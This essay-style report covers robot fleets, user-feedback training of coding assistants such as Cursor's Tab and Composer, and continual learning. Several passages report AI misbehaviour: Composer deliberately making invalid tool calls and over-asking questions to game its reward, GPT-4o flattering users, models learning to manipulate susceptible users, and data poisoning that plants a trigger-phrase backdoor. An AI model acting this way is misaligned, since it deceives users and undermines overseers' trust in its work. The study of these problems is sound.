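The largest run still needed human labour. The fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, so if a person took a minute to label and reset each one, the work would have kept 24 people busy throughout. The robots also depended on the data centre, where six cloud servers trained the policy and computed every robot's movements. This made the fleet more centralised than a fleet of cars that drive themselves between updates.

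### Whether the fleet follows a scaling law

Yu and colleagues tested each phone-packing policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The table compares the failures with a power law fitted to all six fleet sizes:

failures in 120 attempts = 209 × n^(−0.9)

Here n is the number of robots.

| Robots | Success rate | Failures in 120 attempts | Failures under the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
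| Starting policy | 79.2% | 25 | – |
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 | 60 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 | 32 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 | 17 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 | 5 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 | 3 |

The fit is surprisingly good. An exponent of 0.9 means that doubling the fleet cuts failures by 46%, compared with 19% for the exponent of 0.3 used earlier. If the higher exponent held for robot work in general, large fleets would have a very large advantage.

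There is good reason not to extrapolate the steep improvement, because part of it is a larger fleet doing less damage. The starting policy failed 25 times, and the two smallest fleets made it worse. The increase in failures with four robots is far too large to be chance. The increase with eight could plausibly be chance, but eight robots also lowered the success rate on stool assembly, from 81.7% to 75%, and two robots lowered it on phone charging, from 60% to 40%.

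Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets do not collect enough different successes to match the policy's failures. Another likely reason is that Yu's team left the earlier demonstrations and corrections out of the pool. A policy trained only on a few robots' successes may lose some of what it learned from people. Wang and colleagues kept mixing in old data, which may have prevented this loss.

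The failure counts at the other end of the curve are very small. The fall from 16 failures to 2 is convincing evidence that the 96-robot policy was better than the 16-robot one, since luck would produce so large a gap only about once in a thousand comparisons. But it is weak evidence about the rate of improvement, because those two results alone give an exponent of 1.16 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 2. The drop from 6 failures with 64 robots to 2 with 96 could easily be luck. Yu and colleagues also report only one trained policy for each fleet size, so nobody knows how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

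The experiment also cannot separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more experience. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much as 16. Sixteen robots working six times as long might have done equally well. Each run lasted seven or eight hours, so that test would have taken about six working days. If a few machines could eventually produce the same policy, a large fleet would still save time, but its size would matter less.

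There is some evidence that a policy learns different things from different robots. In the earlier stage, Yu and colleagues trained a stool-assembly policy on corrections from one robot, and its success rate on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80%. Having four times as much data might explain part of the difference, but such a large drop suggests the policy had overfitted to one machine, workspace or operator.

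Adding robots did not always help. On stool assembly, human corrections from 16 robots produced a worse policy than those from eight, possibly because the operators could not keep up. When the robots learned from their own successes instead, doubling the fleet from 16 to 32 cut failures only from 9 to 8. The power law from phone packing would have predicted about 5.

A small amount of expert help can also replace many robots. Yu and colleagues tested their own version of RL Token, a 2026 method from several of the Physical Intelligence researchers behind π∗0.6. RL Token leaves the main model fixed and learns small corrections to its movements. One robot made about 40 attempts at packing a phone, with a person controlling around 40% of the movements, and its policy then succeeded 85% of the time. Sixteen robots learning without a teacher reached 86.7%. Larger fleets did much better, so the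 method with less human help seems to have an advantage mainly with many robots.

### Practice that carries over to other tasks

The phone experiment tested the policy on two new robots but not on a new task. Wang and colleagues varied the products and shelves in their grocery tests, and Amin and colleagues tried clothes and a home the robot had not seen. These are useful tests of robustness, but they do not show whether learning to pack a phone makes a robot better at assembling a stool.

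*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) came much closer to testing this, though only in simulation. Korniak and colleagues started with π0.5 and had it pick up household objects in different rooms, counting each combination of object and room as a task. The base policy succeeded about 30% of the time on the training tasks. They then trained it on between 1 and 144 of those tasks, with 200 attempts at each, and tested it on rooms and objects left out of the training.

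They compared three ways of using the experience. One trained the policy only on successful attempts. Another left the policy unchanged but generated 32 possible movements at a time and used a value function to choose the best. The third trained the policy to produce movements that the value function rated highly.

Practising a single task usually made the policy worse at picking up other objects. When it practised more tasks, the two methods that used a value function began to improve its performance on objects it had not trained on. The largest gains were 58 percentage points in unfamiliar rooms and 39 with unfamiliar objects. Training only on successful attempts transferred much less.

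The kind of variety also mattered. Practising with more objects helped with both new objects and new rooms, but practising with one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with other objects. Experience transferred between physically similar objects, such as from spatulas to forks and knives, which need a similar grip. When the training set expanded to include soap dispensers and salt shakers, the success rate on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% for the method that chose among 32 movements.

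These results are evidence of learning that extends beyond the exact tasks practised, but the new tasks were closely related to the old ones. Picking up a knife after practising with a spatula is a much narrower skill than cooking. The method that trained the policy with a value function did best overall, but it also showed negative transfer, making the robot much worse with wine bottles than before. In LIBERO, a second simulated test with more varied tasks, Korniak and colleagues found no comparable gains on unseen tasks, only different amounts of forgetting.

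For robot fleets, this suggests that 96 robots doing 96 different jobs might contribute more to general capability than 96 robots packing phones. It also raises a doubt about the phone-packing method. Yu and colleagues' system uses failures to select examples but still learns by imitating successes, which is closest to the approach that transferred least in simulation. Wang and colleagues used a value function, so their method may be better suited to broad learning, but they did not test the policy on a ninth task.

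Repeating the simulated experiment on real robots looks feasible. The 144-task run used 28,800 attempts, and the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one day. At that rate they would need about three days, although people would have to prepare far more objects and workspaces than they did for phone packing.

### Collecting experience without a fleet

A laboratory can create this variety without first deploying robots. It can pay people to record the tasks it wants, build those tasks in simulation, or train a policy on videos of people. The policy in the experiment by Korniak and colleagues, for example, learned from practice in simulation.

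Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, has taken the first approach. In November 2025 it said that its GEN-0 model had trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and that the collection was growing by 10,000 hours a week. The company also reported its own finding of a power law: more pretraining data reduced the model's error in predicting movements on later tasks. A model that predicts movements accurately may still fail to complete a job. But GEN-0's dataset is far larger than those from the fleet experiments. The 96-robot run produced about 660 robot-hours, including pauses between attempts. At that rate, a fleet working five days a week would need about 290 robots to match GEN-0's weekly growth.

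That advantage might not last. A company with 10,000 robots working similar hours would collect about 340,000 hours of data a week, more than the entire GEN-0 collection in 2025. Customers would also be paying for the work, whereas a laboratory has to pay for every hour it collects. But customers tend to buy a robot to do the same job repeatedly. After a robot has handled a few thousand phone boxes, each further box probably adds little except a rare failure. People recording data for a laboratory can move to a different kitchen or workshop once it has enough examples from the last one.

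Simulation offers even more control. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand could then turn the cube, though it often failed on difficult scrambles. Cloth, liquids and food are harder to simulate than a rigid cube, so simulated practice with them is probably a weaker substitute for real practice. Developers also have to imagine the unusual situations that a working robot would encounter by accident.

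Video of people is cheap to collect and covers almost every physical job, but human hands move differently from grippers, and a camera does not record how hard a hand squeezes. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that its models could learn new tasks from such video only after training on enough different robots, places and tasks. If that finding holds more widely, robot data and human video are partly complements, and a laboratory that already has a broad base model can get more from each.

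The fleets in the recent experiments needed such a model too. QT-Opt spent 800 robot-hours learning to grasp largely from scratch, while Wang and colleagues' fleet improved at eight tasks in 60 robot-hours. Better algorithms account for some of that difference, but much of it probably comes from the pretrained model and the 652.5 hours of recordings. Commercial fleets also depend on earlier training. A company that rented robots to a thousand different workshops could collect data as varied as a purpose-built dataset, along with examples of the rare failures that happen in real work. But workshops will rent the robots only if the robots are already useful, and so far developers have made them useful with data they paid people to collect.

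## Coding assistants and chatbots that learn from their users

Software assistants have already passed that point. Millions of people use them at work, and a provider can update every copy remotely within hours. In a data feedback loop, use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. If such a loop works anywhere, it should work here. Cursor, a company whose coding assistant became Grok Build in November 2026 after SpaceX bought it, has published unusually detailed accounts of running one.

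### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It can show a suggestion whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In about two seconds, it receives as many requests as the 96 AGIBOT robots made attempts in a day. The programmer's response serves as the label, so nobody has to label the results by hand or reset a table.

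Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p, the chance that the programmer accepts the suggestion, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show only suggestions above that threshold. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on any further edits it could lead to elsewhere in the code.

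Cursor improves the model with a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

∇J(θ) = average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here s is the current state of the code, a is what the model did, and R is the reward. π is the probability that a model with weights θ would do a, and J is the average reward. Each update shifts the weights so that accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The equation holds only if the suggestions came from the current weights, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can update the weights again. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At the average rate, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

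The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), assuming they worked the same amount. If they had previously accepted 300 out of 1,000, they would now accept 303 out of 790, and the number they rejected would fall from 700 to 487. Fewer interruptions help programmers concentrate. But Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, and a model can learn that without becoming much better at programming. GitHub's Copilot had earlier used a far simpler tool for the same purpose, a small filter that used 11 features to score suggestions and hid those with low scores.

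### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's own agent, can search a project, edit many files and run commands, so users judge it on larger pieces of work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains why Cursor trains it on real sessions. A data centre can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but simulating the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes her mind and interrupts, is much harder. This is a narrower version of Reed's point that some information does not exist until someone acts.

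Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, calculates an update to all the weights, and releases the new version if tests show that it hasn't got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data is on-policy. Even so, the signal is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress.

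Cursor ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version of Composer while others kept the old one. The new version's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If the first figure is a relative change, a survival rate of 80% would have risen to about 82%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many people took part, how many cycles the improvement took, or how large the margin of error was. They measured only what happened inside Cursor, so one can't tell from the test whether users' feedback helped with anything besides coding. They also don't report how the gain changes with the number of users, which one would need to know to compare this fleet with a larger training run.

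### What Composer owes to central training

Cursor ran that test on Composer 1.5. For its successor, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of central training. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, and pretrained it further on data that was mostly code. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, with the same tools the agent has in the product.

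The table shows each model's results when run with Cursor's software. Figures in brackets are the scores that the models' developers reported using their own software. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions, and the other two are public benchmarks.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
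| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 70% higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench. This result is not directly comparable with the A/B test's, because CursorBench measures success on set tasks and the A/B test measures users' behaviour. Still, the difference is so large that users' live feedback probably accounts for only a small part of what Composer can do. Kimi K2.5 could already do more than a third of the tasks before Cursor changed it.

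The extra training also made the model more specialised. CursorBench resembles the work that Cursor trained the model for, with short, vague requests that require a median of 181 changed lines. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mostly of small repairs, Composer 2 barely beat the score that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. The gain on Terminal-Bench was larger, at 11 to 14 points, so some of the training carried over to tasks set by other people, though all of the tasks involved computers and code.

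Users probably also helped with the central training indirectly. Cursor chose simulated tasks to match the most common uses of its product, and it could hardly have known those uses without customers. A company may get more from a fleet by finding out what people ask for and building thousands of similar practice tasks than by training on each person's reactions. The company can repeat a simulated task, make it harder, and check the answer with a program.

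Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, followed this approach. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a report from the newsletter The Batch, says that it kept Kimi K2.5 as its base but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. When the model called the wrong tool, the training software also gave it a written hint about better ones, which provides far more information than a bad score. On an independent index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Opus 4.7 cost $4.14. That is an excellent result for a specialized model, but Cursor was still catching up with general models.

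### When users reward the wrong thing

Composer learned two ways to increase its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed instruction to open a file. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failure. For example, if success earned 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success would be worth −0.4 on average, so the model would do better by making an invalid request and getting 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

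Composer's other trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which it learned because part of its reward depended on its edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them, and the share of replies containing an edit would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Cursor had deliberately given Tab zero reward for doing nothing, because an autocomplete program often should not make a suggestion, but in Composer a zero reward for doing nothing let the model avoid work that the user had asked for.

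Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because people trying to finish their work will complain. This is partly right, but Cursor discovered the excessive questions through its own monitoring. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users really want, and on users disliking the behaviour, which they don't always do.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The automatic tests had looked good, and people in the A/B test had liked the new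 version. Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead.

The ratings probably reflected what people liked. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. The problem can also be too rare to show up in an average. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

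A user's approval is evidence of competence only if the user can tell good work from bad. A programmer will notice that a button is missing from a page, but she may approve code with a security hole that causes trouble a year later. Cursor's measure of whether an edit survives is better than a thumbs-up, because bad code often breaks something and is then removed. But code can also survive because nobody has looked at it since. As models become more capable than the people who judge them, approval becomes less informative, and the provider needs another check, such as tests, expert review or the eventual result.

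Longer tasks may help with part of this. Most users now respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours before reporting back. Users would then give fewer but clearer judgements, because they would be assessing finished work. But the learner, like the tea-making robots, would have only one result for many actions.

### How quickly the returns fall

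In their work on data feedback loops, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish between learning across users and learning within one user. Tab learns across users, since each programmer's choices improve the model that all of them receive. A chatbot learns within one user when, for example, it remembers how she likes her letters written. Learning across users gives a larger company a better product to offer new customers. Learning within one user doesn't benefit new customers, but it makes existing ones reluctant to leave, because a rival would have to learn their preferences from scratch.

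Learning across users matters more for general capability because only it improves a shared model. Even then, Hagiu and Wright find in a 2020 article that a company's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve. They contrast smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat needs only a few days to learn a household's habits, so a new competitor soon catches up. A driver-assistance system keeps gaining from additional data because unusual road situations are numerous and dangerous.

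In 2019, Patrick Bajari and colleagues measured such a curve for Amazon's forecasts of weekly sales. Statistical theory suggested that the error would fall roughly in line with

1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products in a category and T is the number of weeks of sales data for each. Four times as many weeks should therefore halve the second part of the error. Longer histories did improve the forecasts, with diminishing returns. But with a few exceptions, adding more products made no difference, so Amazon gained little about one product from its sales of others. Its forecasts also got better over the years after allowing for the amount of data, which suggests that improved methods helped too.

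If coding assistants learned the way Amazon's forecasting models did, a million sessions spent building shopping websites would barely help someone programming a heart monitor. They would probably help more than that in practice, because large pretrained models share much more between subjects. But the Amazon result suggests that the value of sessions depends on their subject as well as their number.

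Search engines are closer to assistants, because people can type anything into them. In 2017, Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker reported that keeping users' past searches for less time had little effect on the accuracy of search engines' results. Tobias Klein and colleagues showed where more data does help by varying the amount of user data available to a small search engine called Cliqz while keeping its algorithm the same. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the overall difference in quality between the two came from less popular searches.

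A large company also has its greatest advantage in rare searches. In its 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, a US court cited an analysis of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

Tab's traffic illustrates how this might work for coding. A situation that comes up once in 10 million requests would occur about 40 times a day. A rival with a tenth as many users would see it four times a day, which is still more than a hundred times a month. A situation that comes up once in 10 billion requests would reach Tab every 25 days and the rival every eight months. The rival could therefore collect enough examples of common problems by waiting, but Cursor would keep a large lead on very rare ones unless the rival's base model had already learned the answer from a manual or an old discussion online.

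Market share can also be a misleading guide to the value of data. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted wanted to keep using it. The researchers switched the default to Bing for other users, many of whom never changed it back. They also used Microsoft's search records to estimate that giving Bing access to Google's search and click data might do little to change market shares. Habit and mistaken beliefs about quality can therefore keep users and the data they generate with one company, whether or not the extra data makes its product much better. The same could happen with chatbots, though people can more easily use several at once.

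### Who holds the loop

Cursor had the users, but according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), it relied heavily on larger AI companies for its underlying technology, and those companies were selling rival coding tools. In April 2026 Cursor also said that a shortage of computing power was holding back its own models, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX, by contrast, had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and owned enormous data centres, but few businesses used its models, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

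SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) emphasised access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", meaning the chips used for training, and the stronger and cheaper models they would make possible. Cursor had one of the fastest data feedback loops in the industry, yet it sold itself at least partly to get more central training. The $60 billion price also covered a product, a team and a customer base, so it doesn't show what the loop alone was worth.

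The two companies were already working together before the purchase was complete. In a June statement quoted by Fortune (2026), SpaceX said it had been training a model with Cursor for several months. That model, Grok 4.5, came out in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports SpaceX's claim that Grok 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. It is unclear how much of the model's performance came from Cursor's data and how much from SpaceX's chips.

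Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor from 12 November. OpenAI said this was because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Musk had admitted in court that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. The owner of a coding assistant that offers several companies' models is well placed to do this, because it can see both what each model wrote and whether the programmer kept it. Contracts may forbid the owner to train on that record, but the model's developer has to trust the owner to comply.

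The threat to Cursor was less serious than it looked. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express's *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor. Composer was also safe because Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published and could not take back. A company with a feedback loop from its users is in a much weaker position if it has neither its own base model nor one that nobody can withdraw.

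OpenAI then changed its mind. On 12 November it extended access temporarily, and on 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor and promised to keep offering other companies' models, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement covering its GPT-6 models, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that neither company has explained these protections. Outsiders therefore can't tell what Grok Build is allowed to learn from a session in which the programmer uses Astra.

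The large laboratories can also train on some of their own users' sessions. In August 2025, Anthropic started asking people with personal accounts whether it could use their chats and coding sessions for training. It said this would help future models improve at skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning, and that if users agreed, it would keep their data for up to five years. OpenAI's policy has been to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Neither company appears to have published a test like Cursor's that shows how much the sessions improved a model.

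Both companies exempted business customers' data from training by default. Cursor attracted developers partly by promising that model providers would not retain their code. The laboratories can therefore learn a good deal from students, hobbyists and people working on personal accounts, but much less from banks, hospitals and engineering firms, whose work is the hardest to find in public text.

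## Copies that learn on the job and pool what they learn

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to learn most from that kind of private work. In June 2025 he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that people are useful mainly because they build up context, study their failures and improve with practice, while a language model is no better at a job after six months than on its first day. He thought that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. But if models could learn at work, copies doing different jobs could combine what they learned, and one model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

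In December, Patel described a biologist who often has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a training program for every small task at every employer would not be worth the money.

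Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described something similar on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He imagines releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but learns very quickly, and letting it become a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. He expects such a learner in five to 20 years. Patel raised the idea of merging the copies. Sutskever answered that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but he didn't commit to predicting an intelligence explosion.

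David Silver and Richard Sutton make a related argument in their 2025 essay on the "era of experience". They think that human writing is running out as a source of progress, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the world. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of a rater's opinion of its advice. But one of their main examples is AlphaProof, which generated about 100 million proofs inside DeepMind's data centres. The essay therefore supports Patel's claim that models need experience, but not his claim that deployed copies have to supply it.

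Patel and Sutskever also start by assuming a copy that can enter any workplace and become competent within months. Such a copy is already general in most of the ways that matter, and somebody has to build it before there is a fleet. Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Patel suggests that it would be just as valuable inside a laboratory. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 operations and expects training runs to use 10^27, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model learned as efficiently as a person, a laboratory could probably take it far beyond human level with the computers it already had. It would still need the fleet to gather knowledge that nobody has recorded.

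### Notes, context or weights

An agent can keep a lesson in its context, the text it reads while it works, or in its weights. A lesson in context is available at once and doesn't affect the agent's other skills, but the agent has to reread it every time. Training the lesson into the weights removes the need to reread it but can damage other skills.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave an agent running on a small open-weight model 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one software library, organising files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting queries to one database. The agent worked through each setting's tasks in order, and they scored its attempt at each task before it learned from that task. The table shows the best result for each approach.

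| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight changes from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Earlier attempts, in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Context alone produced about 90% of the gain from context and weight changes combined, which is good evidence against the view that only weight changes count as learning. But the sequences were short, with 21 to 44 tasks each. In the longest, the database setting, weight changes did slightly better than context. Agents that relied on context there also became more likely to submit answers without first running a test query, and adding reinforcement learning restored much of that checking.

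Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks developers only need to keep scaling the systems they have. He expects the result to be indistinguishable from the way people learn, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026). Mowshowitz responds to Patel's examples in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argues that a saxophone pupil might manage with written notes if they ran to millions of words and the pupil could build tools and start again as often as necessary. If a coding assistant undoes an improvement because it has lost the reason for it, the programmer can record the reason in a code comment. He also points out that human employees are expensive to train, and that some bring in no profit for years.

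These replies work best for skills that somebody can put into words or software. The biologist may not be able to say how she recognises a macrophage, although a model could keep her labelled slides in its context as examples. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* raises a deeper objection in the discussion below the post, arguing that a model reading its context can only choose among ideas it can already represent. If the right idea is not among them, a longer context won't help. This matters more for scientific discovery than for learning an employer's filing system.

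The size of the context window is a more practical limit. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the software tasks it covers, the record of attempts at one task typically ran to more than 80,000 tokens. An agent that produced five such records a day for 250 days would have 100 million tokens after a year. In January 2026, several companies' models had context windows of one or two million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a window of two million tokens would grow to 100 million in about 14 months. But Epoch AI adds that using such long contexts could be too slow or expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms.

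An agent can also summarise and search its records, so Lambert may well be right about a single copy. But a million copies would produce 100 trillion tokens a year. Each copy could search a shared library for a relevant case, but could read only a tiny fraction of the library. Training is the best available method for turning that much text into skill.

### Learning without forgetting

When a developer trains a model on something new, the update changes weights that also store older skills, and the model may lose them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and adds a small correction:

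W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, as in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, B and A together have about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Removing the correction restores the original model, but a small correction can store only a limited amount of information.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating a small model as it moved from tool use to finance questions and then to biology. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions, gained almost 40% in finance but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only one method finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects. It used the previous version of the model as a teacher, which kept the new version from drifting too far from the old one.

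The same restraint made these methods slow to replace old facts in a second test, where the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning worked best for changed facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards. None of the eight methods was good at both retaining knowledge and replacing outdated facts. An accountant needs to do both, remembering how to read a balance sheet while forgetting last year's tax rate.

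Other researchers are changing the models themselves. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Its largest version had 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose where in its weights to store new material, with a reward based on both what it learns and what it forgets.

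### From many copies to one model

Suppose that every copy can learn at its own workplace. The provider then has many slightly different models and wants one. It could try to add up their changes. If θ₀ stands for the weights all copies started with and θᵢ for the weights of copy i after a year at work, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ × [(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + … + (θ_N − θ₀)]

where λ sets the strength of the changes. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues merged eight image classifiers in this way and kept about 91% of the accuracy of the separate models. Two years later, Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight language models with as many as 64 billion parameters, and found that merging worked better with larger models and stronger base models.

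Merging a million copies may be much harder than merging eight. If λ is 1/N, the formula is a plain average, and a lesson that only one copy in 1,000 has learned enters the merged model at a thousandth of its strength. A larger λ would preserve that lesson but would also exaggerate whatever all the copies have in common. DiLoCo combines its sites' changes every few hundred steps, before the copies drift far apart. Copies that spent a year in different jobs would drift much further, and averaging them would tend to erase the rare lessons that are the main reason to have so many copies.

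The alternative is to merge the experience and train one model on it, as the car, robot and coding fleets do. Gou and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that language agents' lessons can be combined this way. They had a model attempt each of 749 software tasks several times and kept the records. The same model, now acting as a teacher and given a task's record, wrote what it would do next at each step of the recorded attempts. They then trained a student model to choose the same actions without seeing the record. The teacher didn't have to carry out the actions it wrote, so this stage needed no new attempts.

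| Model | Success rate on the 749 tasks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5.3% |
| Trained directly on the records | 8.0% |
| Student | 51.4% |
| Original model with each task's record in context | 76.4% |

The student kept about 65% of the gain from having the records in context. Training directly on the records kept less than 4%, probably because the records are full of mistakes and dead ends. The method also needed far fewer attempts than ordinary reinforcement learning, which used 9.6 times as many to reach 17.7%.

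This result is impressive for pooling because a single set of weights absorbed lessons from hundreds of tasks. But the model was tested on the same tasks it had practised, so its scores measure how well it retained those lessons, not whether lessons from one job help with another. All the tasks were also in software, where lessons rarely conflict.

Lessons from real workplaces would often conflict. Two hospitals may have different rules for the same drug, each correct for its own patients and equipment. A pooled model that learned a compromise would be wrong in both, so the model would have to learn that the answer depends on the hospital. A provider could keep such local rules in a separate LoRA correction for each customer and pool only the rest, but someone would have to decide which lessons are local.

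Some lessons are also confidential. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to extract lessons from users' sessions and train them into a model without access to the users' own systems. But the provider still needs records of the sessions, which a bank may refuse to share. Patel also raises the possibility that users might deliberately teach the shared model something harmful. Work published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this would be easy. About 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, and models with 13 billion parameters were no harder to corrupt than much smaller ones. The provider of a fleet with millions of sessions a day would have to find a few hundred bad ones.

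### The predictions for 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

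With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong. In June, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested leading models on sequences of related problems in six fields. One was a database of product reviews with obscure column names, where an agent that had worked out the names could answer later questions with fewer queries. To separate learning from ability, they ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

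gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

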